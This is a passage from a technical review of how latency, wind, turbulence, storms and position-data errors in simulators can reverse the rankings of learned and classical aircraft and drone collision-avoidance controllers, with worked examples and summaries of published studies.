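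Its rival acts 20 seconds ahead. Looking that far ahead is harder, and the rival fails to recognise 5 dangerous encounters in every 1,000. When it does act, it can still gain 289 metres after a 3-second delay. (A real aircraft would reach some limit on its sideways speed first, but the rival has seven seconds to spare.)

Now suppose the sideways distance needed in each encounter is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 metres. The late controller fails whenever it can't gain the distance needed.

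| Latency | Distance gained by late controller | Failures per 1,000, late controller | Failures per 1,000, early controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 144 m | 0 | 5 |
| 1 s | 121 m | 0 | 5 |
| 2 s | 100 m | 0 | 5 |
| 3 s | 81 m | 190 | 5 |
| 5 s | 49 m | 510 | 5 |

In a simulator without latency, the controller that acts late has 5 fewer failures per 1,000 than the other controller. With 3 seconds of latency, it has 185 more. The order changes just above 2 seconds, when the late controller has no spare time left.

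Adding a delay of 1 or 2 seconds to the simulator would therefore not have helped, because tests at those delays rank the controllers in the same wrong order as tests with no delay. The late controller's perfect record in these tests also does not show how close it is to failing. Developers need to test up to the longest delay expected in service, and preferably beyond it. The late controller may also be easy to fix. If it acted 15 seconds ahead, it could tolerate 5 seconds of latency, although it might then miss some encounters too.

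### Networks trained for short and long delays

*Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Pitch Control under Delay Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wada, Araujo-Estrada and Windsor, 2021) describes an early physical test of learned controllers under delay, in a wind tunnel. A shaft held half of a radio-controlled aeroplane to the tunnel wall so that it could only pitch up and down. A neural network moved the elevator 20 times a second to follow a set sequence of pitch angles.

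Wada and colleagues trained 25 networks in simulation, five each with delays of 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400 milliseconds. All the groups reached about the same total reward in training, but networks often did much worse when the simulated delay exceeded the one they had trained with, particularly in the groups trained with 0 to 200 milliseconds. One network trained with no delay did better than one trained with 100 milliseconds, so the training delay alone was not enough to predict which network would tolerate delay better.

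Wada and colleagues then ran eight of the networks in the tunnel, at wind speeds from 10 to 20 metres per second. Those trained with short delays tended to make the nose oscillate, especially in faster wind. Wada and colleagues estimated the effective delay from which networks oscillated, and put it at 200 to 300 milliseconds. The communication delay they had measured between the computer and the aircraft's electronics peaked at 15 milliseconds, less than a tenth of that estimate. They attribute the rest to mechanical effects, such as flexing in the elevator linkage, which a developer would miss by measuring only the data link.

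The size of the delay helps explain the oscillation. A push that should oppose the motion starts to reinforce it once it arrives more than a quarter of a cycle late. Wada and colleagues estimated the cut-off frequency of the aircraft's pitch response at 1.3 cycles per second. At that frequency, a delay of 15 milliseconds is 2% of a cycle, but 250 milliseconds is about a third.

Networks trained with long delays moved the elevator more gently and did not oscillate. But at low wind speeds they often stopped short of the target angle, because their gentle commands did not overcome friction in the shaft. The training simulator did not include friction. When Wada and colleagues ran it with a 250-millisecond delay, it reproduced the oscillations well but not these offset errors. Correcting only the delay would have led the simulator to overstate the performance of networks trained with long delays.

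The choice of measure could also hide oscillation. In simulation with a 150-millisecond delay, one network oscillated at a wind speed of 20 metres per second, but its average angle error was about the same as at 10 metres per second. The total reward did differ between the two speeds, because it included penalties for fast pitching and fast elevator movement.

The estimate of the effective delay is rough because the tunnel results come from few networks, with only one trained at 300 milliseconds and one at 400, and the researchers judged the oscillations by eye.

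### When drones hear about each other's plans too late

Delay also affects how aircraft coordinate. Kondo and colleagues compared non-learned planners for groups of drones. Each drone plans its own path and broadcasts it, and the others plan around it.

In MADER, a drone computes a path, checks it against the paths it has received, and then quickly checks whether another path arrived during that check. If one did, the drone starts again. Otherwise it commits to its path and broadcasts it. This prevents collisions if messages arrive instantly, but with a delay, two drones can commit before either receives the other's path.

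RMADER, the robust version, replaces the quick recheck with a waiting period. The drone broadcasts its proposed path but keeps flying its old one, which is known to be safe, while it repeatedly checks for conflicts. It switches to the new path only if it finds none. If the wait is at least as long as the longest possible message delay, two drones cannot unknowingly commit to conflicting paths.

Kondo and colleagues simulated ten drones that started on a circle of radius 10 metres and each swapped places with the drone opposite. They ran each planner 100 times at each delay. EGO-Swarm is another planner that does not account for delay, and the slow version is the same planner with its speed and acceleration limits halved. The table shows the percentage of simulations with a collision.

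| Planner (none learned) | No added delay | 50 ms added | 100 ms added |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGO-Swarm | 64% | 84% | 84% |
| Slow EGO-Swarm | 14% | 25% | 22% |
| MADER | 15% | 38% | 42% |
| RMADER | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without added delay, MADER and Slow EGO-Swarm had collisions in about the same number of simulations. On those results, a developer would probably choose MADER, which finished in an average of 6.3 seconds, compared with 11.7 for Slow EGO-Swarm. With 100 milliseconds of added delay, MADER had collisions in nearly twice as many simulations as Slow EGO-Swarm, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Speed may be part of the explanation, since a slower drone travels less far before other drones receive its plan.

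MADER's 15% in the first column is partly due to delay, because the computer running the simulation could not always deliver messages immediately, even when no delay was added.

RMADER is safer than MADER, but its flights take longer. In the 100-millisecond simulations, RMADER with a wait longer than any delay averaged 10.4 seconds per flight, against MADER's 6.3. A shorter wait, covering about 75% of the delays, reduced the average to 7.3 seconds, also without collisions. However, zero collisions in 100 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of about 3%, and the shorter wait doesn't guarantee safety. The longer wait's guarantee depends on knowing the maximum delay, which can be difficult for a radio link that sometimes loses messages.

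RMADER was also safer than MADER in real flights. Kondo and colleagues flew six drones in a space of about 9 by 7.5 metres, with five flights of roughly a minute for each planner. A separate safety system detected seven potential collisions in the MADER flights and none in the RMADER flights. The real message delays were much larger than those in the simulation with no added delay, which would therefore have been a poor guide to MADER's safety in flight.

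### How much delay is too much?

Krátký and colleagues tested a faster planner, also not learned, which needs only the current positions and velocities of other drones. It compensates for old data by projecting each drone forward from its last message in a straight line at constant speed. They simulated four drones swapping places, with message delays of up to 400 milliseconds and update rates down to twice a second, and ran 100 flights for each combination of delay and update rate.

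The planner still worked with delays of up to 50 milliseconds and with rates as low as ten messages a second. Collisions rose significantly when the delay exceeded 100 milliseconds and the rate fell below ten messages a second.

A simple calculation shows why the limit is so tight. If another drone accelerates at *a* after its last report, the straight-line prediction is wrong after τ seconds by as much as

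$$\tfrac12 a\tau^2$$

With a 100-millisecond delay and ten messages a second, the data can be 200 milliseconds old just before the next message arrives. At 40 m/s², the highest acceleration in Krátký and colleagues' tests, the position error can then reach 0.8 metres. They counted a collision when the centres of two drones came within 0.5 metres. With a 50-millisecond delay, the error is at most 0.45 metres.

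By the same formula, airliners can tolerate much longer delays. An airliner in a 25-degree bank accelerates sideways at about 4.6 m/s², so a straight-line prediction from radar data six seconds old is wrong by up to about 80 metres. That is less than 1% of the 5-nautical-mile separation minimum, but more than half of the 150-metre horizontal threshold for an NMAC. A radar delay that hardly matters for a controller separating traffic could therefore be serious for one preventing collisions at close range.

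Krátký and colleagues also flew three drones outdoors nine times, and the drones always stayed at least 1.79 metres apart. These flights did not test the planner's limits, because the prediction error would typically have been at most 0.2 metres, given an average delay of 14 milliseconds and accelerations of up to 30 m/s².

Collision rates measured in one set-up do not carry over to another. MADER succeeded in 94 to 98% of ten-drone swap trials in Krátký and colleagues' comparison, but avoided collisions in only 85% of Kondo and colleagues' simulations, even with no added delay. The two groups used different speed limits, acceleration limits and simulation settings.

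### Does training with delay solve the problem?

The drone studies test planners with a delay but do not compare delay with other omissions. Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) make that comparison for road traffic signals in their benchmark, *Sim2Signal*. They trained signal controllers in one traffic simulator and tested them in another, which stood in for the real world. After adjusting the two simulators to give similar travel times, they introduced one difference at a time, such as noisy sensors, failed detectors, slower vehicles or delayed commands.

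The controllers made a decision every 10 seconds, and the delayed commands took effect 20, 30, 40 or 60 seconds later, so two to six decisions were pending at any time. Real traffic signals can have such delays because a countdown has to finish before the lights change. Delay caused a larger median increase in average travel time than any other kind of difference.

It was also one of the easiest to correct. Rafi and colleagues tested four approaches on ten road networks:

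| Approach | Trained with delay? | Predicts the traffic when the command takes effect? | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore-Delay | No | No | Small |
| Oblivious-Q | Yes | No | Small |
| Delayed-Q | Yes | Yes, by stepping a model through the pending commands | Large |
| PRLight | Yes | Yes, in a single step | Large |

Oblivious-Q trained with the delay but still chose its actions from the current traffic alone, and it recovered little of the performance lost to delay. The theory above predicts this result, because training with delay is of limited use to a policy that cannot account for its pending commands. Such training helped Wada and colleagues' networks more, possibly because they had a memory layer that could retain information about earlier steps, although Wada and colleagues did not test networks without one.

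Prediction worked even when the assumed delay was wrong. Both successful methods assumed a delay of 20 seconds, but they greatly reduced the gap over a set of tests with delays of up to 60 seconds.

The result may not apply directly to aircraft. Delay came out worst partly because of how large Rafi and colleagues made it relative to the other disturbances. They trained with only one random seed, so small differences between methods may not be reliable. More importantly, they measured the delay gap by travel time, not safety. The simulator that stood in for reality turns would-be crashes into emergency stops, so its collision counts are almost useless as a measure of safety. A late signal change mostly makes drivers wait, but a late turn can leave an aircraft unable to avoid a collision.

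### Does the simulated clock stop for a language model?

A language model can act as a traffic controller by reading a text description of the aircraft and writing commands. Small policy networks usually compute an action in milliseconds, but a language model may take seconds, or minutes if it writes out long reasoning first.

Whether a simulation counts the model's computing time depends on how the developer connects the model to the simulator. With the Gymnasium interface, the simulator advances only when it receives an action, so the simulated clock stops while the model computes. A reply that takes 30 seconds therefore causes no more simulated delay than one that takes 30 milliseconds. In reality, two airliners approaching head-on at 480 knots each would get 8 nautical miles closer in 30 seconds.

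Pausing the simulation while a model computes its reply favours slow models. Suppose that, under this setup, one model resolves 98% of conflicts and takes 40 seconds to reply, while another resolves 95% and takes 2 seconds. If 10% of conflicts leave less than 40 seconds to act, and these are otherwise no harder than the rest, the slow model's success rate without the pause is at most 0.9 × 98%, or about 88%. The fast model's rate would stay close to 95%.

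The average reply time can understate the delay, because difficult situations are likely to produce longer replies and conflicts can occur together. If four conflicts arise at once and a single model handles them one after another at 15 seconds each, the last pair of aircraft waits a minute. Extra steps, such as asking the model to check its answer, add to the wait.

A simulator that keeps running during the reply can instead make the model look worse than it is. If BlueSky ran at ten times normal speed, a 5-second reply would take 50 simulated seconds.

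A reader can tell which case applies to a study by comparing the simulated time when the model received the traffic description with the simulated time when its command took effect. If the two are the same, the simulator's clock stopped while the model prepared its reply. The developer can correct this by measuring reply times on the hardware intended for operation and advancing the simulator by that much time before applying each command. By then the aircraft will have moved, and a command that suited their old positions may cause a new conflict. The test should therefore include any final check that the operational system would make before issuing a command, and the time that check takes.

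## How do wind, turbulence and storms change the results?

Steady wind changes an aircraft's speed over the ground, and so when it reaches each point on its route. Turbulence and gusts push the aircraft about from second to second. Storms close part of the airspace and make pilots leave their planned routes. Many simulators include only one of these effects, and each omission favours different controllers.

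### Steady wind and the time of a crossing

An aircraft's velocity over the ground is its velocity through the air plus the velocity of the wind. An airliner with an airspeed of 460 knots covers 500 nautical miles in an hour with a 40-knot tailwind, and 420 with a 40-knot headwind.

The simplest wind model applies one wind to the whole airspace. More detailed simulators use a wind grid, which lists the wind at regularly spaced points and times. The grid can come from a forecast or from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. *Conflict Resolution for Wind-Optimal Aircraft Trajectories in North Atlantic Oceanic Airspace* (Rodionova, Sridhar and Ng, 2016) used forecasts with points half a degree apart, or about 30 nautical miles from north to south. A grid like this misses most changes in the wind over shorter distances.

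A uniform wind is a weaker test than it seems. If two aircraft have velocities **a**<sub>1</sub> and **a**<sub>2</sub> through the air and the same wind **w** acts on both, their relative velocity over the ground is

$$(\mathbf a_1+\mathbf w)-(\mathbf a_2+\mathbf w)=\mathbf a_1-\mathbf a_2$$

If both aircraft hold their headings and airspeeds, the wind cancels out and they pass at the same distance as in still air. Wind matters more when the aircraft have to follow fixed routes, because it can be a tailwind for one and a crosswind for the other.

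For example, suppose aircraft A flies east and aircraft B flies north at the same altitude, both with an airspeed of 460 knots, on routes that cross. The forecast wind is 40 knots from the west. A is 200 nautical miles from the crossing, so a planner expects it there in 24 minutes, and times B to arrive 90 seconds later. If B reaches the crossing a time τ after A, their closest distance is

$$d=\frac{v_A\,v_B\,\tau}{\sqrt{v_A^2+v_B^2}}$$

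where *v<sub>A</sub>* and *v<sub>B</sub>* are their ground speeds. The planner therefore expects them to pass 8.4 nautical miles apart.

The real wind turns out to be 20 knots. A arrives a minute late, while B, flying across the wind, arrives about 4 seconds early. The gap shrinks from 90 seconds to 26, and the aircraft pass 2.4 nautical miles apart, less than half the 5-mile minimum.

### Why the true wind flatters long-range planners

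The error in an aircraft's predicted position is roughly the wind error multiplied by how far ahead the prediction is made. A 20-knot wind error puts the predicted position off by 8 nautical miles after 24 minutes, but by only 0.7 after two minutes. A controller that works two minutes ahead may avoid even that error, because the ground speed it receives from radar or ADS-B already includes the effect of the wind.

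If a simulator gives the planner the same wind the aircraft will fly in, it eliminates wind forecast error. This helps methods that plan far ahead the most, because their errors would otherwise be the largest.

Rodionova and colleagues found a clear reversal of this kind, although none of their planners was learned. They used 29 days of transatlantic traffic from July 2012, with 1,000 to 1,200 flights a day. When every flight took its best route for the forecast wind, 400 to 600 pairs of flights a day came into conflict under a reduced separation standard of 30 nautical miles. The basic planner delayed departures by up to 30 minutes and bent routes until no conflicts remained. The researchers then tested the plans in four other winds, made by shifting the forecasts 6 or 12 hours earlier or later.

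They also tried planners that allowed for several winds. The table shows the percentage of the original conflicts that each planner resolved, averaged over the earlier and later shifts.

| What the planner used | Original forecast | Shifted 6 hours | Shifted 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast only | 100 | 86.3 | 80.7 |
| Average of the five winds | 90.5 | 88.1 | 84.2 |
| Lowest and highest winds, separately | 93.6 | 93.2 | 91.2 |
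| Range of possible arrival times | 94.6 | 94.6 | 94.2 |
| All five winds | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

The basic planner ranked first in the wind forecast it had planned with and last in all the other winds, so a developer who tested only in that forecast would have chosen it.

The size of the reversal is less certain. All the alternative planners used information from the five winds used to test them, so real weather would probably reduce their lead. Shifted forecasts also only approximate the difference between forecast and actual wind.

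Rodionova and colleagues found that the daily number of conflicts before planning barely changed across five winds, but only about 70% of the conflicts in a given wind occurred in all five. Conflicts between aircraft on nearly parallel routes mostly persisted, while those at a single crossing point appeared in some winds but not others. A simulator can therefore match the real number of conflicts but get many of the conflicting pairs of aircraft wrong.

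### Planned drone traffic over Vienna

In *Conflict Detection and Resolution for Constrained Urban Airspace*, Badea (2025) studied how planning before departure works with tactical resolution, which means manoeuvring to resolve conflicts during flight. His methods are not learned either. He used BlueSky to simulate delivery drones flying above the streets of central Vienna, with 120 to 240 departures a minute and a required separation of 32 metres.

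He compared four levels of planning:

- none, with random altitudes;
- a planned altitude for each drone;
- a planned altitude, route and departure time;
- all of these plus a required arrival time at every waypoint, which the drone meets by adjusting its speed.

He ran each level with and without a tactical method that predicted conflicts up to 10 seconds ahead and slowed drones down to avoid them. Of the 960 simulations, 480 included wind and 360 included late departures.

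In calm air and with no late departures, the most detailed plan combined with tactical resolution had the fewest losses of separation. Planning routes and departure times as well as altitudes helped only a little more, because planning altitudes alone resolved most conflicts.

Badea then added winds of 2, 4 and 6 metres per second. Even the lightest wind greatly increased losses of separation for drones with planned altitudes or routes but no required arrival times. Drones with required arrival times coped with light wind but had difficulty in stronger wind, because they normally cruised at 15 m/s and could reach 18, which left 3 m/s to make up for a headwind. In a 6 m/s headwind along a street, a drone at full speed flies 3 m/s slower than planned and is more than 32 metres behind after 11 seconds.

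Late departures had a worse effect. Even in the mildest case, where 10% of flights left late by an average of 10 seconds, losses of separation increased greatly at every level of planning. A drone that leaves 10 seconds late is 150 metres behind its plan, nearly five times the required separation. In still air, it needs 50 seconds at full speed to catch up. During that time, it passes through gaps the planner had assigned to other drones.

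Tactical resolution recovered part of the performance lost to both wind and delay. As the wind strengthened, it kept the average severity of losses of separation about the same, whereas severity increased without it. It needs no forecast because it uses the drones' current positions and velocities.

Badea used a simple wind model. If the rooftop wind has speed *w* and makes an angle θ with a street, a drone's ground speed along that street changes by

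$$\Delta v=w\cos\theta$$

The wind stays constant throughout each simulation. The model leaves out crosswinds, gusts and the eddies that form around buildings, which could all make it harder for a drone to stay above its street. The simulations therefore test whether drones arrive on time more than whether they can hold their position.

A follow-up, *Resilient conflict detection and resolution for high-uncertainty constrained urban airspace operations* (Badea, Ellerbroek and colleagues, 2025), tested a less exact kind of plan, which limited how many drones could pass an intersection in a window of 5, 10 or 20 seconds and left the remaining conflicts to tactical resolution. Without wind or delay, the 20-second version was about as safe as a plan with required arrival times. When 30% of flights left late, by 30 seconds on average, the plan with required times had more losses of separation than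 the 20-second version. In one pairing, it did only about as well as the 5-second version. A simulator without late departures would have shown the two methods as nearly tied, although they differ clearly in more realistic conditions.

The 20-second version made flights about 5% longer. Unlike in the earlier study, the plan with required times worked well in wind, but the strongest wind tested was 4 m/s, compared with 6 m/s before.

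### How robust was the 2022 learned controller?

Reinforcement learning seems well suited to handling wind because a policy can be trained in many different wind conditions. *Lateral and Vertical Air Traffic Control Under Uncertainty Using Reinforcement Learning* (Badea, Groot and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy trained to guide ten aircraft to their destinations by changing their headings and speeds every five seconds. The paper reports that the policy remained robust to position errors, late execution and wind.

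| Conditions in training and testing | Losses of separation per episode |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 0.52 |
| Wind, with position errors at half of the time steps | 0.48 |
| Wind, with position errors at every time step | 0.79 |
| Half of the actions late | 0.78 |
| Every action late | 0.83 |

The small improvement in the second row is probably due to chance. The figures are averages over 100 episodes, so the totals are 52 and 48 losses of separation, and two such totals can easily differ by 10. The increase to 79 is harder to attribute to chance.

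Each row describes a different policy, trained in the conditions listed. The results therefore show that a policy can learn to cope with these disturbances if its simulator includes them, but not that a policy trained in a simulator without wind would cope with it.

The disturbances were also mild. Position errors were at most 500 metres, about 5% of the 5-nautical-mile minimum. Delays were at most 3 seconds, while a spoken instruction to an airliner can plausibly take 16 seconds to take effect. Once a delay ended, the aircraft changed heading and speed instantly.

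The wind reached 30 m/s (58 knots) but was the same everywhere throughout each episode. As shown above, a uniform wind largely cancels out of the relative motion between aircraft, though it still affected how they flew towards their destinations. The policy also needed no forecast, since it received new positions every five seconds. Badea and colleagues never tested wind without position errors, so its separate effect is unknown.

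Balloon research provides stronger evidence about uncertain winds because it includes real flights. A stratospheric balloon steers by climbing or descending to an altitude where the wind blows in a useful direction, so a wrong forecast can send it the wrong way. In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020) trained a controller to keep balloons near a chosen location, using past winds with random variations added. In a 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific, it outperformed the balloon company Loon's previous algorithm. The result supports training on many plausible winds, although a balloon has far longer to correct a mistake than an aircraft avoiding traffic.

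### Gusts and the Dryden model

Gusts last for seconds or less. The usual way to simulate them is the Dryden model, which turns random noise into gusts of realistic strength and duration. For the gust speed *u* along the direction of flight, the model is

$$\frac{du}{dt}=-\frac{V}{L}\,u+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2V}{L}}\;\eta(t)$$

where *V* is the airspeed, σ is the typical gust strength, *L* is the typical length of a gust and η is white noise. The first term makes each gust die away over about *L*/*V* seconds, and the second keeps adding new ones.

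Because gusts change direction, their effects on position partly cancel. If gusts of 1 m/s each last about a second and carry the aircraft with them, they typically displace it by about 35 metres in ten minutes. A steady error of 1 m/s in the wind displaces it by 600 metres over the same period. Leaving out gusts is therefore often reasonable when simulating traffic minutes ahead, but not when simulating a landing.

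The Dryden model does not represent sudden, organised changes in the wind, such as the downburst beneath a thunderstorm, the wake of another aircraft or the edge of a sheltered area behind a building. Its gusts also follow a normal distribution, so extreme gusts are very rare.

### Perched landings in real wind

Researchers at the University of Bristol used the Dryden model to train controllers for a perched landing, in which a small fixed-wing aircraft pitches up and stalls just above the ground, like a bird settling on a branch. The aircraft has no thrust during the manoeuvre and steers by moving its elevator and sweeping its wings forwards or backwards.

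In *Reinforcement learning for a perched landing in the presence of wind* (2021), Fletcher, Clarke and colleagues found that controllers trained with wind and gusts earned higher average rewards in real flight than those trained without them.

Fletcher, Clarke and colleagues then tried to improve on this in *Improvements in learning to control perched landings* (2022). The baseline controller appears to have already trained with wind and gusts. A second trained with further random variation, including sensor noise, delays and different starting speeds. A third had the same extra variation, plus a larger network, a short memory of earlier observations and better training settings. The table gives their average rewards in simulation, where a perfect landing would score close to 1.

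| Headwind | Baseline | Extra variation | Extra variation and other improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0.205 | 0.212 | 0.244 |
| 2 m/s | 0.202 | 0.162 | 0.316 |
| 4 m/s | 0.077 | 0.135 | 0.222 |
| 6 m/s | 0.009 | 0.053 | 0.090 |
| 8 m/s | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

Which of the first two controllers performs better depends on the wind. The baseline does better at 2 m/s and worse at 4 m/s, so the choice between them would depend on which speed was tested. All the controllers fail at 8 m/s. The aircraft enters the manoeuvre at an airspeed of 13 m/s, 5 metres up and 40 metres from its target. Against that headwind, its initial ground speed is only 5 m/s, and it comes down well short.

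On the first day of flights, with variable winds gusting to about 5 m/s, the controller with extra variation earned an average reward of 0.011, compared with 0.006 for the baseline. But without a single landing that earned 0.248, its average falls to 0.001. On most attempts it probably did worse than the baseline, although it did better overall in simulation. It often pitched up early and appeared to stall, which it had not done in the simulator. Fletcher and colleagues suspect that their aerodynamic model was missing something, which more varied wind would not correct.

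On the second day, in steadier winds of about 5 m/s gusting to 8, the third controller averaged 0.044 and the baseline 0.008. They ranked in the same order in simulation, but the third controller differed in so many ways that its lead cannot be credited to the disturbances in its training. It still landed an average of 14.6 metres from the target, and the baseline 20.8.

Fletcher and colleagues list a gust length of 2, while the standard setting for light turbulence at low altitude is 200 metres. The 2 may be a misprint. If it is correct and in metres, a typical gust in training was a jolt lasting about 0.15 seconds. An equally strong gust at 200 metres would have posed a different problem for the controller, because it would have lasted about 15 seconds, longer than the landing, and acted more like an error in the steady wind.

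### Storms as moving obstacles

A traffic simulator can represent a storm as a region that aircraft may not enter, usually a polygon drawn around heavy rain on weather radar. The polygon moves at a set speed, and the controller has to route aircraft around it by changing their heading or altitude. A controller that can only adjust speeds along fixed routes, such as Aziz and Wei's, can delay aircraft but not route them around a storm.

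Real storms also grow, merge and decay, and some are low enough to fly over. If a storm's forecast speed is wrong by 10 knots, its predicted edge will be off by 5 nautical miles after half an hour. A simulator that gives the controller the storm's true future position therefore favours long-range planning, as does one that supplies the true wind.

The polygon is also unrealistic because pilots see the weather on their own radar, and one may fly through a gap that another refuses. A simulator in which every aircraft obeys every instruction will probably favour controllers that send traffic through narrow gaps.

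Storms also force the same traffic into less space. If aircraft move at random, the number of encounters is proportional to *N*²/*A*, where *N* is the number of aircraft and *A* is the area. Closing half the airspace therefore doubles the encounters, even before counting the effect of many pilots choosing the same detour. Learned controllers can be sensitive to changes in traffic density. When Badea and colleagues tested their policy with 20 aircraft instead of the 10 used in training, losses of separation rose from 0.52 to 7.22 per episode. Doubling the number of aircraft quadruples the encounters under the same formula, so this test was harsher than closing half the airspace, but losses rose by far more, almost fourteenfold.

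None of the traffic studies in this section simulated storms, so their rankings apply only when all of the airspace is open. Testing them in storms would require hiding each storm's future path from the controllers and letting some simulated pilots refuse instructions.

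## How do errors in position and surveillance data change the results?

The simplest traffic simulators give the controller every aircraft's exact position and velocity. In flight, the controller has only the reports that aircraft broadcast, which can be noisy, drift slowly, fail to arrive or be falsified in an attack. Different controllers perform best under different kinds of error, so a simulator that includes position errors can still rank controllers incorrectly if it models the wrong kind.

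### What a position report contains

An ADS-B report contains an aircraft's position and velocity from a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as GPS, and codes for the quality of that data. The Navigation Accuracy Category for position gives the radius of a circle that contains the error 95% of the time. This radius is less than 93 metres for category 8, 30 metres for category 9 and 10 metres for category 10. The Navigation Integrity Category (NIC) gives a wider radius that the error should almost never exceed without a warning. US rules normally require the NIC radius to be less than 0.2 nautical miles (about 370 metres).

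*A Component-Level Model of Automatic Dependent Surveillance* (Madden, 2018) traced the errors from the GPS receiver on one aircraft to the software on another, for a NASA study of parallel approaches to runways as little as 700 feet apart. The receiver had 3 metres of position noise, and encoding the report limited its precision to about 5 metres. A report took 1.4 seconds to go from measurement to use. The software had the time of the measurement, so it could project the position forward to correct for all but 17 milliseconds of that delay. At 480 knots, this reduces the position error caused by the delay from about 350 metres to 4. US rules allow 0.6 seconds of uncorrected delay, or about 150 metres at that speed.

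Many studies replace this chain with a single random error. Madden warns that the usual version makes errors equally likely in all directions, which can distort estimates of very rare collisions between landing aircraft. That version also leaves out the processing delay on the receiving aircraft.

### Why drift is harder to remove than noise

If every report has a new, independent error, a controller can remove most of the error by averaging. Real satellite errors change more slowly. Around 2010, Mohleji and Wang, in *Modeling ADS-B Position and Velocity Errors for Airborne Merging and Spacing*, reported that GPS position errors stay correlated for four to eight minutes. They modelled the error as a Gauss–Markov process, in which each error is a fraction of the previous one plus a new random part:

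$$y_n=a\,y_{n-1}+u_n,\qquad a=e^{-\Delta t/T}$$

Here *y<sub>n</sub>* is the error in report *n*, *u<sub>n</sub>* is the new random part, Δ*t* is the time between reports and *T* is the correlation time.

For example, suppose the 95% radius is 30 metres. Mohleji and Wang's formula gives a standard deviation of 30/2.448, or 12.3 metres, along each axis. A filter receives one report a second and averages 60 of them, after correcting for the aircraft's motion. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 12.3/√60, or 1.6 metres. If the errors drift with a correlation time of five minutes, the standard deviation of the average is 11.9 metres, almost the same as for a single report.

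Suppose two drones must pass at least 50 metres apart. Controller A averages a minute of reports and aims for 60 metres, while controller B uses only the latest report and aims for 90 metres. The two drones' position errors are independent, so the standard deviation of the error in their separation is √2 times that of one drone.

| Type of error | Losses of separation per 1,000 encounters, A | Losses of separation per 1,000 encounters, B |
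|---|---|---|
| Independent | less than 0.01 | about 10 |
| Drifting | about 275 | about 10 |

Controller A appears much safer than controller B when the simulated position errors are independent, but B is much safer when the errors drift, even though the 95% error radius is the same in both cases.

Drifting errors are less harmful than independent ones to a controller that calculates speed by comparing successive positions. In this example, independent errors typically shift an aircraft's apparent position by 17 metres along each axis from one second to the next, while drifting errors shift it by only 1 metre. A simulator with independent errors would make such a controller look worse than it is.

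A filter's estimate of its accuracy can also be wrong. In the example, a filter designed for independent errors would give an uncertainty of 1.6 metres when the true uncertainty was 11.9 metres. García Crespillo, Joerger and Langel (2020) warn that even a model that includes drift can give misleading error estimates if its correlation time is wrong. They developed models that give a safe upper bound when the designer knows only a range for that time.

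If two aircraft share the same position error, such as both appearing 40 metres too far east, the measured distance between them is still correct. The error does affect their measured distance from buildings and from aircraft located by radar, which do not share it. Drones in a city may share less of their error, because reflections from buildings affect each receiver differently.

### Missing and false reports

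The easiest way to simulate lost messages is to drop each one independently with a fixed probability. If aircraft send one message a second and 80% arrive, the chance of losing a given ten in a row is about one in ten million. A real drone that passes behind a building for ten seconds could lose all ten. A simulator with independent losses therefore rarely tests how a controller handles a long gap.

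Jamming drowns out satellite signals, and spoofing imitates them to produce a false position. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ cites industry data showing more than 430,000 incidents of jamming and spoofing in 2024. Interference often shows up in the quality codes that aircraft report, such as the Navigation Integrity Category (NIC), which is normally 7 or higher. *Wide-Area GNSS Interference Monitoring with CYGNSS GNSS-R Delay-Doppler Noise Floor Observations* (2026) confirms interference during announced tests over White Sands Missile Range by looking for at least four aircraft reporting a NIC of 6 or lower at the same time.

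Spoofing can falsify an aircraft's reported position without changing its integrity codes, such as the navigation integrity category (NIC). The Australian organisation FrontierSI describes aircraft that falsely appeared in Australian airspace because of spoofing thousands of kilometres away. It found that inconsistent tracks can reveal spoofing even when onboard integrity indicators look normal. A simulator that lowers the NIC whenever a position is false would therefore overstate the performance of a controller that uses the NIC to decide which reports to trust.

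False positions can also change how aircraft fly. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* includes a warning that crews abandon more approaches when their systems behave abnormally, and that this can lead to losses of separation, especially if incorrect ADS-B data make it harder for air traffic control to monitor aircraft. A simulation that only adds errors to otherwise normal traffic omits the combination of more abandoned approaches and degraded surveillance.

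### Two classical methods with noisy positions

A 2025 BlueSky study, *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms*, tested whether errors equally affect two conflict-resolution methods, neither of which is learned. One is MVP, the repulsion-based method from the earlier comparisons. The other, the velocity-obstacle method, makes the smallest velocity change that should prevent a loss of separation.

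Two drones flew on a collision course at the same altitude. The methods acted when they predicted that the drones would come within 50 metres of each other in the next 15 seconds. Position and velocity data were updated once a second, and each update had an 80% chance of arriving. The researchers added independent errors to position, velocity or both, and ran each configuration 50,000 times.

The two methods performed about equally when one drone flew at 20 knots and the other at 5 or 15. They differed when both flew at 20 knots on nearly the same heading. With headings 2 degrees apart and errors in position, MVP kept the drones more than 50 metres apart in over 98% of runs, compared with about 4% for the velocity-obstacle method.

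At that angle, the drones approach each other at less than 0.4 m/s, and a small position error can change which side they seem likely to pass on. The velocity-obstacle method makes a small correction that often leaves the predicted miss distance close to zero, so the next report can reverse the manoeuvre. MVP pushes the drones further apart, which makes a reversal less likely. At 30 degrees, both methods needed only one manoeuvre.

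The errors probably widened MVP's lead without changing the ranking. The researchers report no BlueSky runs without errors, but both methods choose velocities that avoid the conflict when the data are correct, so they would probably have nearly tied in such runs. The study is good evidence for ranking these two methods in encounters between two drones with independent errors. It does not show how much the missing messages mattered, because the reception rate was 80% throughout.

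The study is weaker evidence about absolute risk. It gives the position accuracy as 30 metres at 95%, but its standard deviation of 6.1 metres corresponds to a 95% radius of only 15 metres.

Their calculation of missed conflicts also assumes that errors are independent from one report to the next. For two drones due to pass 45 metres apart, they calculate a 0.319% chance that a system looking 5 seconds ahead never detects the conflict, and a 0.025% chance for a system looking 7 seconds ahead. They get these figures by multiplying the chances of missing the conflict at each report. With errors of the size they used, any one report has about a 28% chance of putting the predicted distance above 50 metres, so that the system misses the conflict. If the error barely changes during the encounter, the reports tend to be all right or all wrong, and the system misses the conflict about 28% of the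 time however far ahead it looks.

### Training a policy on corrupted positions

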